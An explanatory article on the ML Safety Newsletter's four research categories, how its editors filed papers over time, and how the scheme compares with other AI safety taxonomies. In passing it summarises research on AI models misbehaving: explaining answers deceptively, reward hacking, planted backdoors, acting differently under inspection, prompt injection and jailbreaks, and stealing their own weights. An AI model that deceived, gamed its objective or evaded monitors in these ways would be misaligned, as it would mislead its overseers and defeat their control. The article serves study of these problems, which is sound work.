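# The ML Safety Newsletter's four categories: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety

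## What are the newsletter's four categories?

The ML Safety Newsletter summarises technical research on making machine learning systems safe. Dan Hendrycks, then a researcher at UC Berkeley, started it in October 2021. In the opening issue, *[MLSN #1]: ICLR Safety Paper Roundup*, he promised a monthly letter on empirical work, meaning papers that test real models, and wanted it to be "palatable to the broader machine learning research community". Much of that issue covered papers submitted to ICLR, a large annual machine learning conference. By the eighth issue, *MLSN 8: Mechanistic interpretability, using law to inform AI*, the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, was writing the newsletter for the same audience.

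The newsletter's first issue sorted its papers under robustness, monitoring, alignment and "External Safety", which became systemic safety in 2022. The scheme comes from a research agenda that Hendrycks wrote with Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley. To follow the scheme, a reader needs to know roughly how people make a model and what safety engineers mean by a hazard.

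A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, engineers set starting values for the weights, feed in an example, measure the error in the model's output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this until the results are good enough or the budget runs out. The formula for the error, or for the reward if the model learns by trial and error, is called the training objective. The engineers don't write the rules that the finished model follows, and nobody can simply read those rules off the weights.

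Hendrycks's 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, defines a hazard as a source of danger that could cause harm. A shark is a hazard, for example, but it poses no risk if nobody goes into the water. One common hazard for models is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use.

With that vocabulary, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, set out four areas that they considered ready for research.

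| Category | In brief | What the work tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstanding hazards | Build models that hold up against adversaries, unusual situations and Black Swan events |
| Monitoring | Identifying hazards | Detect malicious use, watch a model's predictions, find functions that nobody expected |
| Alignment | Steering models | Build models that represent human values, even ones that are hard to specify, and pursue them safely |
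| Systemic safety | Reducing hazards of deployment | Use machine learning against wider dangers to how people handle these systems, such as cyberattacks |

A Black Swan is an event that lies outside past experience and has extreme effects.

### Robustness

Stop signs are the agenda's main example of a rare-event problem. Most look alike, but some are tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel. A driver should also ignore some legible ones, such as those on a shirt, on the side of a bus or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), a preview of the agenda, adds an ambulance in front of a green light and the reflection of a pedestrian. Each case is rare, but a fleet of cars will encounter many of them, and a single mistake can kill. As of 2021, even models trained on petabytes of driving footage still failed on unusual road scenes.

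The 2010 Flash Crash shows the same weakness on a larger scale. Automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements and then to one another's reactions, and about a trillion dollars of share value was lost within minutes. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that human-level performance would be too low a standard here, since people also coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. They want tests that push models until they fail, and research on "competent errors", such as when a digital assistant is able to book a flight with a credit card but books one to the wrong city.

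The other half of robustness is withstanding adversaries. In the standard laboratory version, an attacker adds a change δ to an image x, subject to a size limit ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, and succeeds if the model misclassifies x + δ. (With p = ∞, no pixel may change by more than ε.) Changes too small for a person to notice are often enough. In the agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues criticized researchers for fixating on this one version. Malware only has to get past the detector, whether or not it resembles a harmless program, and someone trying to fool a copyright filter can rotate the picture. They rated adversarial robustness the least neglected of the agenda's twelve problems, though they thought unforeseen kinds of attack still got too little attention.

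### Monitoring

Monitoring work is meant to help the people who operate a model. The comparison is with nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, where staff run dangerous machinery for years with few disasters, partly because they learn about problems early.

A classifier that can recognise a fixed list of objects may label a picture of something not on the list with high confidence. An anomaly detector should flag the picture so that a person can look at it or the system can fall back on something cautious. The detector must catch most anomalies without raising too many false alarms. If one input in 10,000 is anomalous and the detector wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs, staff will see about a hundred false alarms for every real anomaly and will probably stop looking.

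Calibration concerns whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 200 days and it rains on 140 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If it rains on only 100, or 50%, the forecaster is overconfident. The same check works for a model, using the share of its answers given with 70% confidence that were correct. An operator who can trust a model's stated confidence knows when to rely on the model and when to overrule it. It is harder to keep that confidence accurate on data unlike the training data.

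A well-calibrated forecaster is not necessarily useful, however. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. The Introduction to ML Safety course, which Hendrycks built around the four categories in 2022, pairs calibration in its *Schedule* with "sharpness", which measures how definite the forecasts are.

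Operators also need honest outputs. In one experiment that Hendrycks describes in the textbook, researchers trained a language model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option (a), and the model learned to pick (a) every time. When they asked it to explain its answers to questions where (a) was wrong, it gave plausible arguments for (a) and never mentioned the pattern in its training, so anyone relying on its explanations would have misunderstood how it worked.

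Two further problems concern functions hidden inside the model. One is the backdoor, a fault that an attacker plants during training. A face-recognition system that guards a building might work correctly except that it always lets in anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses. To plant the backdoor, the attacker may only need to post a few doctored images where data collectors will pick them up. Because many products build on the same few base models, a backdoor in one of those models can spread widely.

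Models can develop unexpected capabilities without an attacker's involvement. GPT-3 became able to do arithmetic as its developers made it larger, although nobody had explicitly taught it to. After another model's release, users found that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request markedly improved the pictures. Both discoveries were harmless, but dangerous capabilities might emerge in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest that large laboratories scan their models for undiscovered capabilities. Researchers could test the scans by planting hidden functions and seeing whether the scans find them. Some models might even learn to behave differently under inspection, as simple simulated organisms did when they evolved to "play dead" whenever a monitor was running.

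### Alignment

The alignment problems all start from the gap between what people want and the objective they write down. That objective is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal.

Some goals are hard to specify. A video platform can count clicks and hours watched but can't directly measure its users' wellbeing, so it optimises for hours watched. Value learning, the proposed remedy, would train models to estimate things like wellbeing or fairness from human judgements.

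Other goals are hard to optimise even when they are stated well. Pleasing people this week often conflicts with making their lives go well over ten years. A system that improves itself in small steps from immediate feedback will tend to favour short-term pleasure, while measuring the long-term effects takes ten years. Large goals also break down into smaller ones, and the system can end up pursuing one of those instead of the original.

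Another problem is proxy gaming, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for the goal while failing at the goal itself. In the standard example, a model trained to maximise points in a boat-racing game never finished the race, but got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. The problem is worse when the proxy is itself a neural network that has learned to score outputs as a person would. A second network trained to raise that score is rewarded for exploiting the first one's mistakes, much as an attacker would, so Hendrycks and colleagues consider progress in robustness and monitoring key to solving proxy gaming. They also include "value clarification" because people's values change and today's proxies may be wrong tomorrow. They imagine systems that could reason about philosophy well enough to help correct those proxies.

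Finally, an objective can produce unwanted side effects even without any trickery. Some online platforms maximised click rates as a proxy for enjoyment and got many users addicted. Suggested remedies include agents that prefer reversible actions and leave alone the parts of their surroundings whose value is unclear.

### Systemic safety

A perfectly reliable model can still contribute to a disaster if its owners cannot secure it or their leaders make bad decisions with it. The agenda compares this to nuclear weapons. The devices were dependable, but misunderstandings and political turmoil during the Cold War brought the world close to catastrophe several times.

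One line of work uses machine learning for cyber defence, including detecting network intruders, finding vulnerabilities in code and writing patches. Models run on ordinary software with ordinary vulnerabilities, and the authors also expected machine learning to make attacks cheaper and faster, a danger they still called speculative in 2021. The other line would help institutions make better decisions, for example with forecasting systems that combine more information than a human analyst can. Researchers could test such a system by giving it only the data available before a pivotal historical event and checking its predictions. The authors warn that officials might rely on the forecasts too much or take bigger risks because of them.

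Systemic safety covers only *uses of machine learning* to improve the surroundings of AI systems, which is narrower than the name suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues call governance work integral to safe deployment, but they left out regulation and company policy because they were writing for technical researchers. They also left the list open, and the course later added a lecture on cooperation between AI systems.

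### Kinds of work and kinds of hazard

The four categories are kinds of protective work rather than kinds of danger, and several can apply to the same hazard. Hendrycks and colleagues list the hazards separately in an appendix: known unknowns, unknown unknowns, emergence (dangers that appear only as a system grows or its parts combine), long tails, and adversaries and deception. They then mark which of the twelve problems help with each hazard. For adversaries and deception, they mark problems in all four categories: adversarial robustness, all three groups of monitoring problems, proxy gaming and cyber defence.

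What distinguishes the four, on the later and fuller account, is the part of a risk that each one reduces. That account borrows an equation from disaster planning:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard is how common and how severe the danger is. Exposure is how much people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them. *Risk Decomposition*, a page of review questions on the textbook's website, gives the example of an icy road. Gritting the road lowers the hazard, driving only when necessary lowers the exposure, and wearing a seat belt lowers the vulnerability.

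According to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), alignment reduces the hazards inherent in the model, monitoring reduces exposure to hazards, robustness reduces vulnerability to them, and systemic safety can reduce all three. The Introduction to ML Safety course teaches the same scheme. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* defines monitoring partly as research that reduces exposure to hazards, and alignment as the reduction of inherent model hazards.

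Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation "notional" and use "×" only to indicate that the factors interact. The textbook gives an actual product, with the hazard split into probability and severity, summed over every hazardous event, but even there Hendrycks disclaims mathematical rigour. He uses the product to convey that raising any factor raises the risk, and that reducing any factor to zero removes the risk from that hazard.

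In a favorable example with invented numbers, a company has one model write software and a second model grade it. In 10,000 jobs, the writer tries to trick the grader 100 times, and each successful trick costs the company $1,000, so the hazard is $100,000. A monitor stops half the tricks before they reach the grader (exposure 0.5), and the grader is fooled by one in five of the rest (vulnerability 0.2).

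$100,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = $10,000

Any one of three improvements reduces the expected loss to $5,000: alignment training that halves the number of attempts, a monitor that lets through only a quarter of the tricks, or a more robust grader that wrongly accepts only one in ten. All three together reduce it to $1,250, an eighth of the original loss.

This arithmetic assumes that one factor can change without changing the others, which is often false. Suppose the grader alone would miss 20 of 100 tricks. If a monitor stops 50 tricks, but only crude ones that the grader would have rejected anyway, the same 20 still succeed and the loss is still $20,000. The equation still holds, but halving the exposure has doubled the vulnerability, because the grader now misses 20 of the 50 tricks that reach it instead of 20 of 100.

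Adding up hazards raises a similar difficulty. The textbook sums the estimates for *independent* hazards, but Hendrycks and Mazeika stress that hazards are neither isolated nor independent. They also extend the equation by dividing by the ability to cope, meaning to recover afterwards. If a catastrophe permits no recovery, the divisor is zero and the risk has no limit, so the formula cannot rank such catastrophes.

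### Where the mapping fits badly

The grader example works because the grader itself is under attack. Usually the model is not what is at risk. When a self-driving car misreads a tilted stop sign, the vulnerable party is a pedestrian. A more robust car makes a collision less likely, but the pedestrian would be just as vulnerable if one happened. An engineer from the oil and gas industry raised a version of this objection in a review, *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. The engineer was used to the equation's ordinary meaning, in which greater vulnerability means worse consequences, and found it unclear how a model's ability to generalise would reduce them. One reply is that systems, as well as people, may count as the things at risk. This makes the wording fit, but it measures harm to the model when what matters is usually harm to the people around it.

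The same reviewer objected to pairing monitoring with exposure. In risk analysis, exposure means coming into contact with a hazard, whereas monitoring mostly reveals hazards. Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course, replied to a related criticism in the review that an anomaly detector could recognise situations in which an AI system would be dangerous and stop its use there. That would reduce exposure, but only if an operator or an automatic cut-out acts on the alarm. Similarly, a calibrated confidence estimate, such as an accurate 55%, protects people only if the operator takes it into account.

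Under monitoring, the 2021 agenda also includes work that follows the discovery of a dangerous capability: preventing models from acquiring it or making them forget it. Forgetting makes the model itself less hazardous, which is alignment's role in the equation, and the textbook discusses such "unlearning" under alignment. The agenda also lists honesty under monitoring, but the course teaches it under alignment.

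Alignment fits the hazard term only if it is defined narrowly. The 2021 definition covers representing human values in general, including building systems that might do well in a philosophy olympiad, and it is a stretch to call that hazard reduction. The course's definition is narrower, covering hazards that arise when models pursue the wrong goals. In the textbook, Hendrycks pairs the hazard term with "control" instead of "alignment" and leaves the choice of values to a separate chapter.

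Systemic safety has no term of its own in the equation. A footnote to the 2021 agenda, which contains an early version of the mapping, uses the example of a wet floor. Warning signs stand for monitoring, the sturdier bones of young adults for robustness, and a fan that dries the floor for systemic safety. Drying the floor reduces the hazard, and the footnote gives no example for alignment. The textbook separates systemic safety more openly, deriving three research areas from the equation and then adding systemic safety as work on the environment around the AI.

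Proxy gaming has been placed in three of the four categories. It is an alignment problem in the 2021 agenda, the course teaches its detection under monitoring, and the textbook covers it in the section on robustness. Hendrycks gives a reasonable explanation, which is that researchers can reduce the exposure by flagging the behaviour early, the hazard by limiting the model's power, or the vulnerability by making the proxy more accurate. The category depends on the remedy, so a paper that only demonstrates the problem could go under any of the three.

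## How does the newsletter decide where a paper goes, and has that changed?

A paper on proxy gaming could go under three headings, and the first ten issues contain no rule for choosing one. In most cases, the editors filed a paper by the problem it addressed, regardless of the technique it used.

### Sorting by problem

The clearest case is *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, which Hendrycks filed under alignment in the newsletter's first issue (MLSN #1), even though the remedy it proposed, anomaly detection, is a monitoring method. The paper found proxy gaming in several simulated settings, including traffic control, COVID response and blood glucose control. Larger networks could pursue the proxy more aggressively and do worse on the true objective. Anomaly detection was proposed as a way to spot models that were gaming their proxies.

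Later issues made the same choice even when the remedy was different. MLSN #4 covers a paper on designing objects with some desired property, where each real test is expensive. Researchers train a proxy to predict the test result and let an optimiser search for the design with the best predicted score. The optimiser often finds a design that scores well only because the proxy is wrong about it. The paper's remedy was to build smoother proxies, which are harder to exploit. This is robustness work according to the textbook, but the newsletter again put the paper under alignment.

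Anomaly detection appears under three different headings, so the newsletter does not sort papers by technique alone. MLSN #1 puts it under alignment. MLSN #3 puts it under monitoring, in a summary of a dataset of over 700,000 images of organisms. The dataset tests whether detectors can flag species unlike anything in their training data. MLSN #7 puts it under robustness because the paper used it to defend text classifiers. An attacker who changes a few characters must then fool both the anomaly detector and the classifier.

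### Papers that fit badly

Some papers address several problems, so sorting by problem doesn't give them a single category. PixMix, in MLSN #3, is a training method that mixes fractals into a model's training images. It made models more robust to corrupted images and attackers, and it also improved calibration and anomaly detection, which belong to monitoring. Hendrycks put it under robustness with the title "Fractals Improve Robustness (+ Other Reliability Metrics)", whose bracket refers to the other improvements.

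*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, in MLSN #7, is a harder case. Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. The paper argued that this resembles gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights during training. The editors filed it under alignment, even though they wrote that it was "not an alignment paper". They said they covered it because some people had suggested that language models could learn "inner optimizers", and the paper was evidence in that direction, though it did not show that the whole model was a coherent optimizer.

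The same issue put two other studies of models' inner workings under monitoring. One explained how a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. The other reverse-engineered a small model to explain why it first memorised its training data and only much later learned to generalise. All three papers look inside models and none offers a fix, but the editors connected the paper discussed above to a different worry. So "problem" has to include the editors' view of why a finding matters, which makes the rule much looser than the proxy gaming papers suggest.

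Attacks on language models also ended up in two places. MLSN #9 includes, among its systemic safety items, the security threats that arise when a model reads web pages or controls other software, such as instructions that an attacker has hidden in a page. MLSN #10 opens with attacks that get past a chatbot's safeguards, which is a robustness topic. Both kinds of attack use text written to make a model misbehave. The editors may have been thinking of the application around the model in the first case and of the model itself in the second. That is defensible, but anyone who wants all the work on malicious inputs has to look under both headings.

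### The first ten issues

The table counts full summaries and leaves out the lists of one-line entries that followed them. For #8 to #10, some of the counts are based on the order of the items. MLSN #2, #3 and #4 had no fourth category. MLSN #5 was a special issue on prizes, and MLSN #6 was the first to have a full summary under every heading. MLSN #7 to #10 each gave systemic safety at least as much space as robustness.

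| Issue | Year | Robustness | Monitoring | Alignment | Fourth category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | 2021 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (two one-line entries, as "External Safety") |
| #2 | 2021 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No heading |
| #3 | 2022 | 2 | 3 | 1 | No heading |
| #4 | 2022 | 1 | 2 | 1 | No heading |
| #5 | 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (prizes only) |
| #6 | 2022 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| #7 | 2023 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| #8 | 2023 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
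| #9 | 2023 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| #10 | 2023 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

That makes 50 summaries: 15 each for monitoring and alignment, 12 for robustness and 8 for systemic safety. None of the 17 summaries in the first four issues was about systemic safety, compared with 5 of the 14 in #9 and #10. MLSN #9 also summarises a paper that seems to fall outside all four categories, a conceptual argument that natural selection will favour AI systems over humans.

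The totals understate how many papers the editors sorted. MLSN #3 adds 22 one-line entries to its six summaries. The headings were most useful in those lists, where readers had little other information about each paper.

### Honesty moves from monitoring to alignment

MLSN #1 follows the 2021 agenda in treating honesty as a monitoring problem. Its main monitoring paper, TruthfulQA, uses a set of questions to test whether language models repeat common misconceptions. GPT-3 repeated them, and larger models did so more often. A version of GPT-J with 6 billion weights scored 17% worse than one with 0.125 billion. Training a model to predict the next word in human text rewards it for reproducing human mistakes, and a larger model can reproduce them better.

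Hendrycks's summary attributes this to the objective, saying that simple objectives can accidentally give models an incentive to be misaligned. By that description the paper belongs under alignment, but the newsletter put it under monitoring, presumably because the agenda had put honesty there. So the editors seem to have first decided which problem a paper was about, then looked up which category included that problem. Reassigning a problem to another category therefore moves the papers about it, even if nobody changes their mind about what those papers address.

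The line between monitoring and alignment was already inconsistent by the second issue. MLSN #1 lists a report on building truthful models under monitoring, but MLSN #2 lists a project to build a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant under alignment. MLSN #2 also puts a dataset of deception in negotiations under monitoring, so that issue alone could be read as using monitoring for catching dishonesty and alignment for building honest models.

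The clearest sign of a change in where the newsletter files papers comes between #6 and #7. MLSN #6 includes, under monitoring, a survey of methods for looking inside models. The survey suggests that future work could find out what a model "knows to be true" and compare this with what it outputs. The next issue covers *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which tried to do this. Its method looks for a direction in the model's internal representations along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values, without using labels for which statements are true. On average, its answers were 4% more accurate than those the model gave when prompted directly, which suggests that the model contained more information about the truth than its output showed.

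This paper is about detecting lies and doesn't make the model more honest, so under a division of labour between those two tasks it should have stayed in monitoring with the survey. The editors put it under alignment, along with a one-line entry on honesty in models that handle images as well as text. They doubted that the method was a reliable lie detector, because it might find something other than the model's actual beliefs and a more advanced model might adapt to it.

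The newsletter's parent website, ML Safety, also lists honesty under alignment, which it defines as reducing the hazards inherent in a model. The move makes sense, because a model that deceives its users is hazardous in itself, but it was never complete. In MLSN #10, a paper that adjusts a model's internal activity to make its answers more truthful is apparently under alignment, while a one-line entry on models that give plausible but misleading explanations of their reasoning is under monitoring.

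### Systemic safety takes in governance

The fourth category began in MLSN #1 with two one-line entries, one for an analysis of security flaws in code written by GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and one for a machine learning system for better decisions. The category was absent from the next three issues and returned in MLSN #5 under its new name. The definition in that issue is close to the agenda's and again covers only uses of machine learning. Its example of a danger to address is cyberattacks.

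MLSN #6 kept to that definition, with a forecasting benchmark and a malware detector. The next issue applied it more loosely, including a paper on simulated agents. The agents learned to avoid poisonous berries faster when their society also had a pointless taboo against a harmless berry, probably because the extra rule gave them more practice at enforcing and obeying rules. The editors thought this might help future AI agents to cooperate. MLSN #8 includes a paper that recommends borrowing methods from systems safety engineering, on the grounds that safety depends on how components and organisations work together as well as on how reliable each one is.

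By #9 the category included proposals that don't use machine learning to defend anything. One was a scheme to check whether developers of large models follow rules on training. Specialised chips in data centres would periodically record the contents of their memory, and the developer would then have to prove that permitted training methods had produced those records. An inspector could check this without seeing the training data directly. The paper also estimated how much record-keeping would be needed to catch training runs of different sizes. It assumed that standards for a safe training run, which did not exist in 2023, would be in place by the time the scheme was used.

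MLSN #10 moved further from the definition of systemic safety in MLSN #5. Of the six items under that heading, only a government contest for using language models to find and fix software vulnerabilities clearly meets the definition. The others include a study of whether chatbots make dangerous biotechnology more accessible, a method for proving which data went into a model, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, and a paper on four kinds of international institution.

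The agenda had left out regulation, but the newsletter included governance under systemic safety, the category whose name could most easily cover it. The category had become partly a place for whatever did not concern the model alone. "Systemic" suits this wider range better than "external" did, but readers can infer less about what a paper is likely to contain from a heading that covers chip records, biological misuse and international institutions.

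### Forecasting, from Autocast to Prophet Arena

Forecasting is the only part of systemic safety that the newsletter covers both early and late. MLSN #6 summarised Autocast, a benchmark of questions about world events, such as whether a nuclear weapon would be detonated in Ukraine by 2023. It came with an archive of news articles sorted by date, so researchers could limit a model to what a human forecaster would have known at the time. On yes-or-no questions, the best baseline got 65% right and human experts got 92%, while guessing would have got 50%. The editors cared about forecasting because leaders make rash decisions in crises, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, when they have little time and foresight.

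In 2025 MLSN #16 covered Prophet Arena, a benchmark from a University of Chicago laboratory and the prediction market Kalshi. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. Most of the AI forecasters were better calibrated than the average human forecaster on Kalshi and made more profit, though the best humans still beat all of them. Prophet Arena and Autocast use different questions and scoring, so their results can't be compared directly, but models had clearly improved a lot since Autocast.

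MLSN #16 gives much the same reason for work on forecasting as MLSN #6, that good forecasts help organisations avert disasters. But it doesn't put this work under a systemic safety heading.

### The newsletter drops the headings

Alice Blair, whose LessWrong profile reads "I write the ML Safety Newsletter", is now its main writer. Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter lists Hendrycks and Blair as its authors. The format has also changed. MLSN #16, MLSN #18 (January 2026) and MLSN #19 (March 2026) each have three or four items and use none of the four headings. Every item opens with a one-sentence summary marked "TLDR" and ends with a section called "Why This Matters". Without the long lists of one-line entries, there is little need to sort papers into categories.

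Six of the ten items in those three issues would each fit fairly clearly under one of the old headings. Two papers on attacks against models belong under robustness, and a tool for reading hidden goals from a model's internal activity belongs under monitoring. A test of AI agents against professional penetration testers, a study of how someone might smuggle a model's weights out of a data centre, and Prophet Arena all belong under systemic safety.

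The other four are harder to place:

- Two research groups filtered dangerous material out of training data (#16). The 2021 agenda would put this under monitoring and the risk equation would put it under alignment. One group's filtered models also held up better when attackers tried to retrain them, which is robustness.
- Researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give birds the names that were standard in 1838, and it took on the opinions and dialect of the 19th century on unrelated subjects as well (#18). This is unexpected behaviour for monitoring to find, or else a failure to learn what the trainers wanted.
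- Some users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude hand over decisions about their own lives to it (#19). The setting is at fault, as in systemic safety. But a model trained on user feedback to score conversations often rewarded the disempowering ones, and that is a bad proxy for wellbeing, as in alignment.
- OpenAI trained GPT-5 to confess when it had broken its safety policy (#19). In a quarter of the training, the model did a task and then reported on its own compliance. A second model judged the report, and GPT-5 earned its reward for an accurate confession whether or not it had broken the policy.

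The confession work is about honesty, so it would go under alignment by the newsletter's 2023 practice. But it is meant to help people catch misbehaviour, so Hendrycks would probably have filed it under monitoring in 2021.

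## How does this division differ from those used by alignment researchers?

The newsletter's categories are kinds of protective work, while alignment researchers have mostly grouped research by what goes wrong. The confession work is hard to place in the newsletter's categories because training a model to report its own misbehaviour is two kinds of protective work at once. It is easier to classify by what goes wrong, since it concerns a model that breaks its developer's rules and may know that it has.

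The word "alignment" adds to the confusion because people use it in different ways. Hendrycks distinguishes three in a workshop talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*. Some people mean that a system satisfies its users' stated preferences, which can amount to little more than being good for business. Others mean that the system is trying to do what people want, which is often called "intent alignment" and is the usage Hendrycks prefers. A third group uses the word as a new name for AI safety as a whole, because "safety" had come to suggest only self-driving cars.

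### What each scheme sorts by

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts accidents by where in the design process something went wrong. Its running example is an office cleaning robot. The designers may give the robot the wrong objective. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision. Or they may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object. Finally, the objective may be right but learning may cause the accident, as when the robot experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or takes habits from the office to a factory floor.

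Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote both the 2016 paper and the 2021 agenda, which Hendrycks and colleagues present as a revised and expanded list. The 2016 paper covers accidents and leaves security to others. The agenda's main expansion is to add hidden functions, cyber defence and institutions. Sorting by stage of failure is still in use. For example, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) advises tracing a failure to specification, learning or execution before blaming the objective.

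*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) divides alignment problems by which two goals fail to match. Outer alignment means closing the gap between what the programmers intend and the training objective, while inner alignment means closing the gap between that objective and the goal the trained model pursues. Strictly, the inner problem arises only if the model is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimizer. By analogy, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people have goals of their own and may decide not to have children.

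Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plans for AGI, here meaning AI that matches highly skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They ask who, if anyone, means harm:

- Misuse: a user does.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent.
- Mistakes: nobody does. For example, an AI running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that it needs maintenance.
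- Structural risks: nobody does, and the harm comes from many people, organisations or systems interacting, so correcting one of them would not have prevented it.

They chose this division because defences against a hostile person differ from defences against a hostile model. Monitoring therefore appears twice in their plans, once for users and once for the AI. They also stress that the areas overlap, since a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

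Hendrycks later sorted by cause as well. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written for the general public instead of machine learning researchers, names four sources of catastrophe: malicious use (an intentional cause), an AI race (structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the AI).

Three of those sources roughly match DeepMind's areas, but the two schemes classify accidents differently. In one of the 2023 paper's examples, researchers at OpenAI were training a model to give uplifting responses and accidentally flipped the sign of the reward while tidying their code. Overnight, the model began producing hateful and sexually explicit text. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss this as an organizational accident. It would be misalignment by DeepMind's definitions, because the fault was in the reward, and a wrong objective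 by the 2016 scheme. It can't be placed in one of the newsletter's four categories until someone proposes a response to it.

### Five problems in five schemes

The table shows where five problems fall in each scheme. Interpretability is the study of models' inner workings, and scalable oversight means supervising work that people cannot easily check. An asterisk marks a placement inferred from a scheme's definitions.

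| Problem | Kind of protective work (the newsletter) | Stage that failed (2016) | Goals that don't match (2019) | Who means harm (2025) | Source of catastrophe (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Alignment | Wrong objective | Outer* | Misalignment | Rogue AIs |
| Interpretability | Monitoring | No place* | A way to check inner alignment* | A tool, mainly against misalignment | A defence, under organizational risks |
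| Scalable oversight | Alignment* | Objective too costly to check | Outer* | Misalignment | Rogue AIs* |
| Deceptive models | Monitoring in 2021, later partly alignment | Wrong objective* | Inner | Misalignment | Rogue AIs |
| Cyberattacks | Systemic safety | Out of scope | No place* | Misuse | AI race |

DeepMind's scheme groups the first four problems together because they all relate to whether a model is working against its developers, while the newsletter splits them between alignment and monitoring.

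The schemes also differ in how much they emphasize scalable oversight, which has its own heading in the 2016 paper and is the first step in DeepMind's plan for training an aligned model. In one version, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers so that a human judge can catch errors that nobody would notice unaided. The 2021 agenda has no heading for scalable oversight. The closest it comes is a remark, in the passage on proxy gaming, that future systems might verify statements that take people too long to check.

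The newsletter's scheme is more useful for thinking about cyberattacks, because the distinction between outer and inner alignment doesn't cover them and wasn't meant to.

### Goal misgeneralization

Suppose researchers train an agent to reach the door of a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. Hubinger and colleagues write the reward as

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise

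but during training it always gives the same score as

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise.

Good performance in training therefore doesn't show which goal the agent has learned. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may still navigate well but walk past a door to a red object, which is the wrong target.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns the wrong goal even though its reward was correct. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) would therefore class it as a learning problem, under distributional shift. DeepMind's scheme makes it one of two sources of misalignment, along with flawed specifications. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) covers it in two places. The robustness section includes "competent errors", such as an assistant booking a flight to the wrong city, and the alignment section includes systems that break a goal into smaller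 ones, which their subsystems then pursue at the expense of the original goal.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 2019 paper in both places. It partly supports the first citation, since Hubinger and colleagues call the mismatch a "robustness problem". The second fits less well, because Hubinger and colleagues warn readers not to think of a mesa-optimizer as a subsystem or subagent. They use the term for the whole network, running a search.

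In 2022, the sixth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter summarized the paper *Goal Misgeneralization* under alignment. Rohin Shah is the first author of both that paper and DeepMind's 2025 plan. *Goal Misgeneralization* distinguishes goal misgeneralization from capability misgeneralization, in which an agent breaks down or behaves incompetently in a new setting. It argues that goal misgeneralization is more worrying, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that gets stuck.

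The newsletter's editors doubted that this distinction would last. Capability failures are easy to recognise today because agents freeze or act at random. Future agents will have recovery routines, so a robot that falls over will get up and carry on. If such an agent uses a neural network to identify its goal and the network misreads an unfamiliar situation, that is an ordinary perception error. But the recovery routines would keep the agent working towards whatever the network identified, so it would competently pursue the wrong goal.

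The editors thought that even in people, it can be hard to tell a wrong goal from a right goal pursued badly. Albert Einstein called his part in the Manhattan Project the greatest mistake of his life. He may have had the wrong goal, to build nuclear weapons, or he may have had the right goal, to benefit humanity, and failed to predict the suffering that would follow. The editors worried that if researchers cannot tell these failures apart, work meant to prevent wrong goals may just make models more capable. They preferred narrower projects, such as making models of human values more robust or making agents act cautiously when uncertain.

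A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that a failure is misalignment if the model "knew" that its designers would not want what it did. The commenter added that this test mostly doesn't work for current systems but should work for more powerful ones.

The test settles the Einstein case: if he did not foresee the suffering, his error was one of prediction. It doesn't help with the maze, because so simple an agent has no concept of designers. Shah and colleagues use a similar test in DeepMind's plan but define "know" broadly enough to cover simple systems, so that a model knows about any cause of its behaviour that could in principle be predicted from the model and its training. A model that jokes about death to a user who, unknown to it, is at a funeral has made a mistake, because the cause lies outside the model. Rejecting loan applications because of the applicant's race is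 misalignment, since that cause is inside the model.

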